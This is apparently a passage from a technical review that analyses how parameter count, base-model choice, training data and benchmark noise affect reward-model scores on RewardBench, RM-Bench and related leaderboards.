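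The cutoff at 92 does select for high scorers. It excludes two larger models, Starling-RM-34B at 80.8 and InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model at 90.2, that score below every 8-billion-parameter model in the top group. Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models later reached 96.4 and 97.8, so 95 was not a hard limit.

### Entries that are not independent

The leaders rank in a neat order because most of them are related. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same starting model or had very similar training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trace most of the leaders to Skywork's 2024 reward models. The QRM and URM models share their starting models, while INF-ORM and the GRM series share much of their data. The leaderboard listed 166 reward models at the time, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues say open reward models have stagnated since September 2024.

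Related entries carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose that the scores of the 16 related models have a correlation ρ with one another, once size is accounted for, and that the other four are independent of everything. The average of all 20 is then as reliable as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{20^2}{20 + 16 \times 15 \times \rho}$$

independent models. With ρ at 0.2, the 20 models count as about six. With ρ at 0.5, they count as about three. Nobody has measured ρ, so these values are only illustrations, but they show why counting how many small models made the top 20 says little. If one team picks good data and releases it, and a dozen others build on it at 8 billion parameters, the small models fill a dozen places on the strength of one decision.

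Kinship also has a use. Models of different sizes that share their data come close to a controlled experiment. Skywork's 8- and 27-billion models and the 70-billion INF-ORM all learned from the cleaned set of about 80,000 Skywork pairs:

| Benchmark | Skywork, 8 billion | Skywork, 27 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
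| PPE, preference | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.5 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 67.6 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| Average | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.8 |

Scores for the three related models rise with size in 13 of the 14 steps. The comparison is only loosely controlled, because the middle model started from Gemma 2 and the other two from Llama 3.1, and because INF-ORM's developers also used GPT-4o's ratings. One of the RM-Bench figures is also doubtful, for a reason given below. Shared ancestry makes the leaderboard a poor sample of the field, but the benchmarks still register size.

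### Style preferences in the RM-Bench average

The most striking evidence against size comes from RM-Bench, where NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averages 69.5 and OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter model, averages 71.3. Its developers trained OffsetBias on preference pairs designed to remove common biases.

The average obscures differences between comparisons in which style favours the right answer (Easy), neither answer (Normal) and the wrong answer (Hard). Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, show how little it takes to mislead a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with the physics wrong, and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with a few empty words added at the end.

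This taste comes largely from the training data. In open preference datasets the longer answer is the chosen one 56 to 63% of the time, according to figures that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite, and reward models turn that mild imbalance into a strong preference for length. How strong depends on the pairs, as the columns for individual models suggest:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Average minus Normal |
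|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 | −2.3 |
| OffsetBias | 8 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 71.3 | −1.9 |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | −2.1 |
| Skywork, cleaned pairs | 27 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 | −4.3 |
| LDL-Reward | 27 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 71.0 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 | −4.3 |
| INF-ORM | 70 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | −4.6 |
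| Nemotron-4 | 340 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | −1.9 |

The last column shows how much a preference for style lowers a model's average score. If a model ranks 75% of the Normal pairs correctly, a bonus for elaborate answers can raise its score by at most 25 points on Easy but lower it by up to 75 on Hard. A strong preference therefore lowers the Hard score more than it raises the Easy score. LDL-Reward scores 17.2 points higher on Easy than on Normal and 29.7 points lower on Hard, so its average is 4.2 points below its Normal score.

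Averaging the Easy, Normal and Hard scores can hide an advantage that may well come from size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron beats the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model by 2.3 points on Normal, where style can't help or hurt. It is 12.8 points ahead on Easy but 15.0 behind on Hard, so the two models average 72.2 and 72.1, and the extra 50 billion parameters appear to add nothing.

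Style preference does not explain the 340-billion model's poor result, though. The model has one of the weakest style preferences in the table, and its Normal score of 71.4 is the lowest of the eight. It scores within 0.6 points of the 8-billion ArmoRM on every column. OffsetBias leads it by 2.9 points on Easy, 1.8 on Normal and only 0.8 on Hard, so resistance to style can't be the main reason for that lead either. A more likely explanation is that NVIDIA's training data did not cover the distinctions that RM-Bench tests, but without a smaller model trained on the same data this is a guess.

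What data can do to the average, at a fixed size, is clearer from the reweighting experiments by Wang, Donoway and Murfet. Their simplest weights left the RM-Bench average almost unchanged, but they also tried a finer target, which set a separate goal for each of five kinds of prompt at each of the three difficulties. Next to the effect of a larger model trained on the unweighted pairs, the result looks like this:

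| Change from the 9-billion model trained on unweighted pairs | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finer weights, still 9 billion parameters | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Same pairs, 27 billion parameters | +0.8 | +2.0 |

Reweighting the same training pairs raised the RM-Bench score twice as much as tripling the parameter count did, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by an even larger amount. A developer would therefore choose the reweighted small model based on RM-Bench but the larger model based on RewardBench 2. The RM-Bench result overstates the benefit of reweighting because the researchers used that benchmark to compute the weights. SteerRM, a method that edits a finished model's internal signals without retraining it, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Hard score by 10.3 points and its RM-Bench average by 1.6.

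The RM-Bench average is a poor measure of the effect of size, and the Normal column is a better one. On Normal, the two 70-billion-parameter models score 76.5 and 80.0, while the two 8-billion-parameter models in the table score 71.5 and 73.2. The 340-billion-parameter model remains an exception.

### How much of a gap is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model that gets a proportion p of n prompts right, the standard error (the typical size of that luck) is

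$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

RewardBench 2 is a good worked example because its domains differ so much in size. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct on their combined data. The formula is only approximate for Ties, which has its own scoring rule.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
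| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |

The overall score is the plain average of the six, so its standard error is the square root of the summed squares, divided by six:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.0^2 + 3.9^2 + 3.6^2 + 1.4^2 + 1.3^2 + 4.2^2}}{6} \approx 1.2$$

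The three smallest domains contain under a quarter of the prompts but contribute about 86% of this variance, because every domain has the same weight. If every prompt counted equally, the standard error would be about 0.9.

The 70-billion-parameter model in the same pair has a standard error of 1.1. If the two models had answered different prompts, the standard error of the gap between them would be the square root of 1.2² + 1.1², or about 1.6. A 3-point gap would then be 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

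But the two models answered the same prompts, and that makes the comparison tighter. A prompt that both models get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. Only the prompts on which they disagree matter. If b prompts go to the small model alone and c to the large one alone, the gap is (c − b)/n and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

On precise instructions, the small model got 71 of 160 prompts right and the large one got 67. If 50 of those prompts were the same for both models, the small model alone got 21 right and the large model alone got 17. The standard error of the gap would then be 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 if the models had been tested on separate prompts. The small model's lead of 2.5 points is smaller than either standard error.

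If the models overlap to a similar extent in every domain, the standard error of the overall gap falls from 1.7 to about 1.2. A 3-point gap is then 2.6 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The overlap of 50 prompts is an assumption, because the published tables give only totals and nobody can do the paired calculation from them.

Random variation in training adds to this uncertainty. The RewardBench 2 scores of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs that differed only in their random seed. For the gap between two single runs, that adds about 1.1 points of uncertainty and brings the total to about 1.6. A 3-point gap between one small and one large model is therefore only suggestive. The evidence is stronger when the gap recurs, as it does in the three pairs that Malik and colleagues trained, where the larger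 model led by 2.7, 3.3 and 4.0 points.

Ranks are much less reliable than score gaps. Places 8 to 21 on the RewardBench 2 list run from 76.7 down to 72.5, an average step of about 0.3 points, so the order of neighbouring models there is close to arbitrary. A score's standard error is about 2.5 points on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, but only about 0.5 on RewardBench, because the set is larger and the scores are near the top of the scale. It is also roughly half a point for the seven-benchmark average, so that average is the best available measure of a difference of 2 or 3 points.

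Some discrepancies are too large for sampling to explain. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give the 2-billion-parameter GRM-Gemma2-2B model 88.5 on RewardBench in one table and 80.5 in another table of the same paper. A scalar model makes no random choices when it scores an answer, so the same model should get the same result on the same pairs. Five of the model's other six scores also differ between the tables by 1.9 to 5.9 points, some higher and some lower, although the averages are close, at 66.3 and 65.8. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which could come from different evaluation settings or a copying mistake.

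Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, list RM-Bench scores for many of the same models, and some of those disagree too:

| Model | Skywork-Reward-V2 paper | *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion, cleaned pairs | 64.7 | 72.1 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 72.1 | 68.3 |
| Skywork, 27 billion, cleaned pairs | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 75.4 | 73.8 |

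The 20-billion-parameter model beats the 8-billion one by 7.4 points in the first column and loses to it by 3.8 in the second. The two Skywork models also switch order. The 64.7 looks like the wrong figure, because it comes from an Easy score of 70.5 and a Normal score of 74.2, and no other model in that table scores lower on Easy than on Normal. An Easy score near 93 would give 72.1. If 72.1 is right, the comparison of related models no longer shows a rise in RM-Bench score from 8 to 27 billion parameters, and the gain from Skywork's new data on that benchmark shrinks from 28.1 points to 20.7.

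Errors of this kind matter more than sampling error when judging the effect of size. The expected gain on RewardBench 2 from 8 to 27 billion parameters is about 2 points, and a careless evaluation can shift a score by three or four times that much.

### Where the same benchmarks do register size

The benchmarks can detect gains from size, since scores on them rose with size in almost all the same-recipe series. Even RewardBench scores rise with size until they reach the low 90s. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series built on Qwen3, the RewardBench score is 85.2 at 0.6 billion parameters, 90.3 at 1.7 billion and 93.4 at 4 billion. Doubling the size to 8 billion adds only 0.3 points on RewardBench, but 2.7 on RewardBench 2 and 3.9 on JudgeBench. Crowding near the top of the scale therefore makes RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, nearly useless for comparing strong models, but the newer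 ones still work.

Another matched pair comes from a different team, Wu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on only 20,000 sampled examples. In the fast mode, the models name the better of two answers in a single token. In the slow mode, they write out their reasoning first. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the larger model scores 0.7 points higher in the fast mode and 2.7 points higher in the slow mode. In the fast mode, it gains 1.6 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench but loses 1.9 on JudgeBench, which is less than that benchmark's standard error. Both modes were tested on the same benchmarks, so the difference between their gains must come from the models or from chance.

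Insensitive benchmarks also wouldn't produce the observed pattern of scores. A benchmark that can't distinguish good reward models from better ones compresses scores, which can hide a large model's lead but can't put small models far ahead. Yet the 8-billion-parameter V2 model averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks, 12 points above the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Scores on the same benchmarks also rose by nearly 17 points when Skywork changed the data but kept model size fixed. Benchmarks that can show differences this large could also have shown a large advantage from size, if the bigger models on the leaderboards had one.

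The tests may still contain too few questions that only a larger model could judge. JudgeBench, which draws on hard problems in reasoning, mathematics and code, seems to contain some. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 86.2 on it at the highest effort setting, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter V2 model's 80.0. But OpenAI has not published o3-mini's parameter count, and the model reasons through a problem before giving a verdict, so its 6-point lead could come from the reasoning instead of from size.

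## Differences between models of equal size

Reward models with nearly the same number of parameters can score ten points apart even when one team trains them on the same data, because they start from different models. The choice of starting model can change scores more than a thirteenfold increase in size does.

### Forty starting models and one dataset

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* reports the widest test. Researchers at the University of Southern California trained 40 chat models from ten publishers as reward models on HelpSteer2, a small dataset of human judgments, and scored them on the four main sections of RewardBench. The models had 0.49 to 10.3 billion parameters; the researchers' hardware could not train larger ones.

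They did this twice for every model, once with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and once with regression. In regression, the model learns to predict the ratings that people gave each answer for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and a weighted sum turns the predicted ratings into one score. They searched for a good learning rate for each model separately, so that a setting that happened to suit one family would not decide the result.

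One study controlled for size by sorting models into three size groups and comparing the best in each with that group's Llama 3 model. Llama 3 models were the default choice at the time and made up half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024.

| Parameters (billions) | Training method | Llama model | Best model in the group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
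| 3 to 6 | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
| 6 or more | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |
| Under 3 | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 6 or more | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |

The researchers summarise these gains as 3% to 14%. The 14% figure is the least reliable because it compares models of different sizes, a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1.2 billion. It also comes from the Bradley-Terry runs, which the researchers describe as prone to overfitting and instability. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 with the same loss, and it scored 83.7 on RewardBench, higher than all 40 of the study's Bradley-Terry models. The regression gains, from 3 to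 11 points, are more reliable.

Thirteen of the 40 models have between 7.2 and 8.1 billion parameters, a range of about 11%. Their regression scores run from 72.4, for Microsoft's Phi-3-small, to 86.5, for Qwen2.5 7B, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Size still matters a great deal across the whole set. The correlation between log size and the regression score is 0.79 (only 0.28 in the Bradley-Terry runs), and the best-fitting line rises by 5.3 points per doubling. Models typically score about 5 points above or below that line, so choosing a starting model one standard deviation better than usual for its size raises the score about as much as doubling the parameter count. However, all of these models are small, and small models gain most from each doubling. If starting models of 30 or 70 billion parameters differ as widely, which nobody seems to have tested, the choice among them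 would matter more than several doublings.

### Newer models at the same size

Much of the variation comes from the age of the starting model. Alibaba released three generations of its Qwen models during 2024, in nearly the same sizes, and the study includes all of them. These are the regression scores:

| Generation and first release | About 0.5 billion | 1.5 to 1.8 billion | 3 to 4 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
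|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, January 2024 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | 61.9 | 72.9 | not tested | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 86.5 |

In the last column, scores for models of the same size rose 11.3 points in eight months. Within the newest generation, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points higher than the 1.5-billion one. The newest 1.5-billion model also beat the oldest 7-billion one. At half a billion parameters, newer generations did no better than older ones, so very small models may lack the capacity to benefit from the improvements.

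A leaderboard collects entries over several years, so its reward models are built on base models of different generations as well as different sizes. A developer who started from an older 34- or 70-billion-parameter model lost some of the advantage of size before collecting any preference data.

### Why capability benchmarks pick the wrong starting model

Testing 40 starting models took about 4,500 GPU hours, so it would be useful to predict the best one with less compute. The researchers tried 33 ordinary capability benchmarks as predictors. Among those with a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward model performance, ANLI was the most consistent. It tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool language models.

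Yet the models that scored highest on these benchmarks were often not the best reward models. The researchers measured this with coverage, the share of the best k reward models that a benchmark also ranks in its top k. They discarded every benchmark whose top five included fewer than two of the best five models, or whose top ten included fewer than seven of the best ten. The remaining benchmarks still had low coverage near the top.

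A correlation of 0.8 leaves enough error to explain this. The standard deviation of the 40 regression scores is 8.2 points, so a benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 predicts them with a typical error of

$$8.2 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

The ten best reward models score between 81.0 and 88.1. An error of 4.9 points is small compared with the gap between a half-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one, but it is most of the gap between first and tenth place. Capability benchmarks can therefore distinguish weak starting models from strong ones but can't rank the strong ones. Parameter count distinguishes weak from strong models nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.79, partly because larger models also score higher on the capability benchmarks.

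The researchers combined benchmarks in a regression that could drop any predictor. It kept five: two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic text, a test of following instructions, and the parameter count. On average over the top five to top ten, its coverage was 18 percentage points higher than that of the single benchmark with the highest correlation, which amounts to one or two more of the right models. They fitted the final version to all 40 models and seem to have measured coverage on the same 40, so coverage would probably be lower on new models. Still, the regression kept parameter count alongside the capability tests, which suggests that size carries some information the tests don't capture.

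### What post-training passes on

Two starting models can share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. The Allen Institute for AI published its Tülu 3 model at three stages: after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* scored reward models built from each stage on RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues did the same on RewardBench 2 with different training data. All of these models have 8 billion parameters and start from the same pretrained Llama 3.1.

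| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 72.9 | not listed |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the RewardBench score by 11.3 points, or 15.5%. About four-fifths of the gain came from Chat Hard, which rose from 53.7 to 70.8, and Safety, which rose from 64.7 to 84.9. The later stages lowered the overall score by 3 to 5%. The researchers were surprised that Reasoning fell from 85.8 to 78.5, because the last stage trains the model on mathematics.

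The loss after fine-tuning does not appear on RewardBench 2, where all three stages score within half a point of one another, so it may be specific to HelpSteer2 or to the older benchmark. Llama 3.1 Instruct scores a point below the fine-tuned Tülu model on RewardBench but 4.6 points above it on RewardBench 2. That lead is larger than either family's gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters (3.3 and 4.0 points), although more than half of the lead comes from Ties, the smallest domain.

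Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities acquired in post-training carry over to the reward model, with mathematics as their clearest example. Reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did better on the Math domain than those built from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Tülu 3 70B, whose best Math scores were 69.9 and 67.8. Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, and the choice of starting model affected Math scores more clearly than any mixture of preference data the team tried.

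The Skywork-Reward-V2 models show the same pattern on one fixed dataset. The V2 model built from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scores 71.6 on Math, and the one built from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion scores 59.6, a difference of 22 prompts out of 183. The Llama model does better on most of the other domains and has the higher average (64.3 to 61.3). At 8 billion parameters, the Qwen3 model no longer leads on Math, scoring 77.0 to the Llama model's 77.6.

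### One curated dataset across starting models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether their curated preference pairs would work for any model family, so they also trained reward models from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Together with the main V2 series, this gives twelve starting models and one source of data. Eleven of them have a counterpart of similar size, and their scores, averaged over the seven benchmarks, are:

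| Size | Reward models, by starting model | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion | Gemma 3 1B, 76.3; Llama 3.2 1B, 72.3 | 4.0 |
| About 2 billion | Qwen3 1.7B, 75.2; Gemma 2 2B, 74.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 to 4 billion | Qwen3 4B, 77.8; Llama 3.2 3B, 77.1; Gemma 3 4B, 77.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 to 9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, 85.8; Gemma 2 9B, 82.8; Qwen3 8B, 79.3; Qwen2.5 7B, 75.4 | 10.4 |

The 10.4-point spread in the last row is larger than the 8.4 points that the Qwen3 series gained between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The models in that row differ in size by about a fifth, which would account for about half a point at the Qwen3 rate. The Llama model's unexplained result on RM-Bench means that part of its lead may not be genuine, but the spread without that model is still 7.4 points. Gemma 2 beat both Qwen models in the row, although it came out before them. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model also scored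 slightly higher than Qwen2.5 7B.

At 4 billion parameters and below, the choice of family made much less difference. Three families at 3 to 4 billion finished within a point of one another. Gemma 3 gained only 0.8 points from a fourfold increase in size, which is odd. The larger model's name lacks the suffix that marks Google's instruction-tuned versions, unlike the names of the other three Gemma models. If the team started from the 4-billion model that had only been pretrained, the missing post-training could have hidden a gain from size, though the paper does not say so.

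Gemma 2 gains 8.8 points from 2 to 9 billion parameters, about 4.8 per doubling and more than twice the Qwen3 rate. The Llama series also improves sharply at its last step, to 8 billion. Qwen3 may therefore be the family that benefits least from size on these data, although it is the most regular series and so the natural one for estimating the effect of size.

No starting model was best everywhere. The ranking changed with the preference data:

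| Starting model | HelpSteer2 with regression, RewardBench | V2 data, RewardBench | V2 data, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 95.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 91.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 96.4 | 85.8 |

Llama 3.1 ranks last of the three when trained on a small dataset but first when trained on 26 million pairs. The 2025 study had warned that larger datasets might change its results, and they did change which base model was best. A developer who followed its advice and replaced Llama with Gemma or Qwen would have lost 3 to 10 points with the V2 data. The choice also depends on the policy, since Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best in policy training when it shares a lineage with the policy.

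### Inherited values

Reward models inherit more than ability from the models they are trained from. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues had found that a Llama-based reward model favored "Freedom" while a Gemma-based one favored "Love". To test whether this was part of a general pattern, they had ten leading reward models score words that psychologists have sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). The models scored the words as answers to 54 prompts with varied wordings, half asking for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst.

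The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring answers included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect a consistent preference.

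To trace the source, the researchers looked at the language models themselves, before any reward training. The gap between two models' log-probabilities for an answer acts as an implicit reward, much like the one in DPO. The raw gap is misleading for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability of the word:

$$s(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(y) + q(y)\big)\,\big(\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big)$$

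Here p is Gemma's probability for the answer y and q is Llama's. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the log gap is 1.6 and the score is 0.48. A junk word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a larger log gap, 6.9, but a score of only about 0.000003.

In a comparison of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score in the vocabulary and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one. The gap grew with the size of either model, with one exception. A larger starting model therefore seems to bring more of its family's preferences as well as more ability.

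The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, varying its source and amount, and found the bias surprisingly durable. They tested only one-word answers to a narrow set of questions, so it is unclear how much the preference matters in a full reply. Most of the leaderboards would not reveal it, because they test whether a model can find a factual error or a bug, which a reward model can do equally well whichever word it favours.

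### Model families and the size correlation

These differences weaken comparisons between model sizes on the leaderboards. In the Skywork table of 24 earlier reward models, the 27-billion-parameter models lead the 8-billion-parameter ones by only 0.9 points. The larger models all started from Gemma 2 and the smaller ones from Llama 3 or 3.1, so the gap reflects both size and model family.

The direct comparisons of Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3.1 8B give two estimates of the family difference, and they have opposite signs. On the V2 data, Gemma is 3.0 points worse. On HelpSteer2 with regression, it is 4.9 points better, though that figure is for RewardBench alone. Adding or subtracting the difference for the five Gemma-based entries shows what the table might have looked like if they had started from Llama:

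| Assumed effect of starting from Gemma 2 instead of Llama 3 | Lead of the 27-billion models over the 8-billion ones | Correlation of score with log size, 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.9 | 0.61 |
| 3.0 points worse | +3.9 | 0.60 |
| 4.9 points better | −4.0 | 0.44 |

The overall correlation stays positive in all three cases because it depends mostly on the smallest model and the two largest, none of which is built on Gemma. But between 8 and 27 billion parameters, the same published scores are compatible with either a gain or a loss of about 2 points per doubling, depending on which estimate applies.

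Comparing entries only within a family avoids the problem but leaves fewer models. Scores rise with size in all three families that have entries at more than one size. The gain per doubling of parameters is 1.3 points in Llama 3 (8 to 70 billion), 0.8 in Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion), and 2.4 in InternLM2 (1.8 to 20 billion). Developers still used different data within the Llama and Gemma groups. None of the 24 reward models started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so the table has no Gemma entry of about 8 billion parameters to compare with the four at 27 billion.

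## Kinds of task and reward model for which size pays

Most comparisons of size use scalar reward models, and most benchmarks average a few hard problems with many ordinary requests. Size might matter more for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, or for problems that only a capable model can solve. Published results give some support to both ideas, but several small models beat much larger ones.

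### Reward models that reason in text

*RM-R1* describes generative reward models built in 2025 from the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Each model reads a prompt with two answers, writes an analysis and names the better answer. The developers first fine-tuned the models on about 8,700 analyses written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after OpenAI's o3 had corrected the roughly 25% that were wrong. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 64,000 preference pairs, giving a reward of 1 when the model chose the answer labeled as better and −1 when it chose the other.

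The developers also trained a second series from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason, using reinforcement learning alone. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the scores are:

| Starting models | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, trained by DeepSeek to reason | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 5.6 |

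In the same comparison, the scalar InternLM2 models with 7 and 20 billion parameters score 73.9 and 73.6. The developers conclude that size helps their reasoning models but not scalar ones, citing Skywork's 2024 pair as further evidence. This overstates the contrast, because the Skywork models start from different families and the larger InternLM2 model is ahead when the average covers seven benchmarks instead of three. Still, 3.3 points per doubling is a lot for models that already have 7 billion parameters.

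Extra parameters help mainly on a few kinds of task. On RM-Bench, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the Instruct series' scores by 13.2 points on mathematics, 12.2 on code and 8.7 on chat, but by only 1.3 on safety, where the smallest model already scored 92.6. On code, where guessing gives 50, the 15 scalar models in the comparison score between 49.3 and 59.4, with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron highest. The best 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 74.1.

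However, scalar models do not always fail at code. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model scores 92.8 overall on RM-Bench. If that figure weights the four domains equally, as the averages in *RM-R1* do, the model must score at least 71 on code, because its scores on the other three cannot exceed 100.

### Whether larger models gain more from training

The RM-R1 paper also claims that larger models gain more from training. It plots each model's percentage improvement from training against model size, fits a straight line to the three points and extends the line to 3 and 72 billion parameters. It says the results "strongly support a scaling law".

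Three points are too few for that. Any two points fit a line, which leaves only one to test it, and a correlation across three points has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. The prediction for 72 billion parameters also lies 40 billion beyond a range that is only 25 billion wide. Such a line can miss badly. In the Instruct series, a straight line through the final scores at 7 and 14 billion parameters predicts 87.8 for the 32-billion model, which scored 81.2.

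Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *R3* because they scored their models before and after training. They built generative reward models that judge answers against a rubric, a list of criteria supplied with each prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 14,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only examples where its verdict matched the known label.

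| Qwen3 models | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, untrained | 74.0 | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| RM-Bench, trained | 80.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Gain from training | 6.6 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| RewardBench, untrained | 81.8 | 82.7 | 88.7 |
| RewardBench, trained | 87.5 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| Gain from training | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

The trained scores rise with size, but the largest model gained the least from training on both benchmarks. It scored much higher than the others before training and probably had less to learn from 14,000 examples. The RM-R1 models may not follow their developers' rule either, at least on RewardBench. Their 32-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 85.8 to 91.4, a gain of 5.6 points. Anugraha and colleagues scored the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 at 74.1, and the trained RM-R1 version scores 85.2, a gain of 11.1. The two teams used different prompts,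 so the 11.1-point gain is approximate.

### Small reasoning models that beat larger ones

The 4-billion-parameter R3 model scores 80.6 on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1 for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model built from Qwen 2.5 Instruct. R3 also beats RISE-Judge, another 32-billion-parameter judge built from Qwen 2.5, on two tests of whether a single answer is right. It scores 89.3 to RISE-Judge's 82.8 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 92.0 to 89.4 on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam collection.

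Most of this lead comes from the starting model. Before any reward training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already beats the 32-billion judge, scoring 89.0 on BBH and 91.1 on the MMLU questions. On RewardBench, the 32-billion RM-R1 model scores higher than the 4-billion R3 model, 91.4 to 87.5. Within the R3 series, the 14-billion model beats the 4-billion one on all four of these tests.

Even among reasoning models, larger ones are not better at every judgment. Anugraha and colleagues also had the models decide whether a summary was faithful to the article it summarised. From the smallest model to the largest, the untrained Qwen3 models scored 75.9, 72.5 and 70.2, and the trained ones scored 66.7, 65.8 and 68.5. Training lowered all three scores, and the larger models had little or no advantage.

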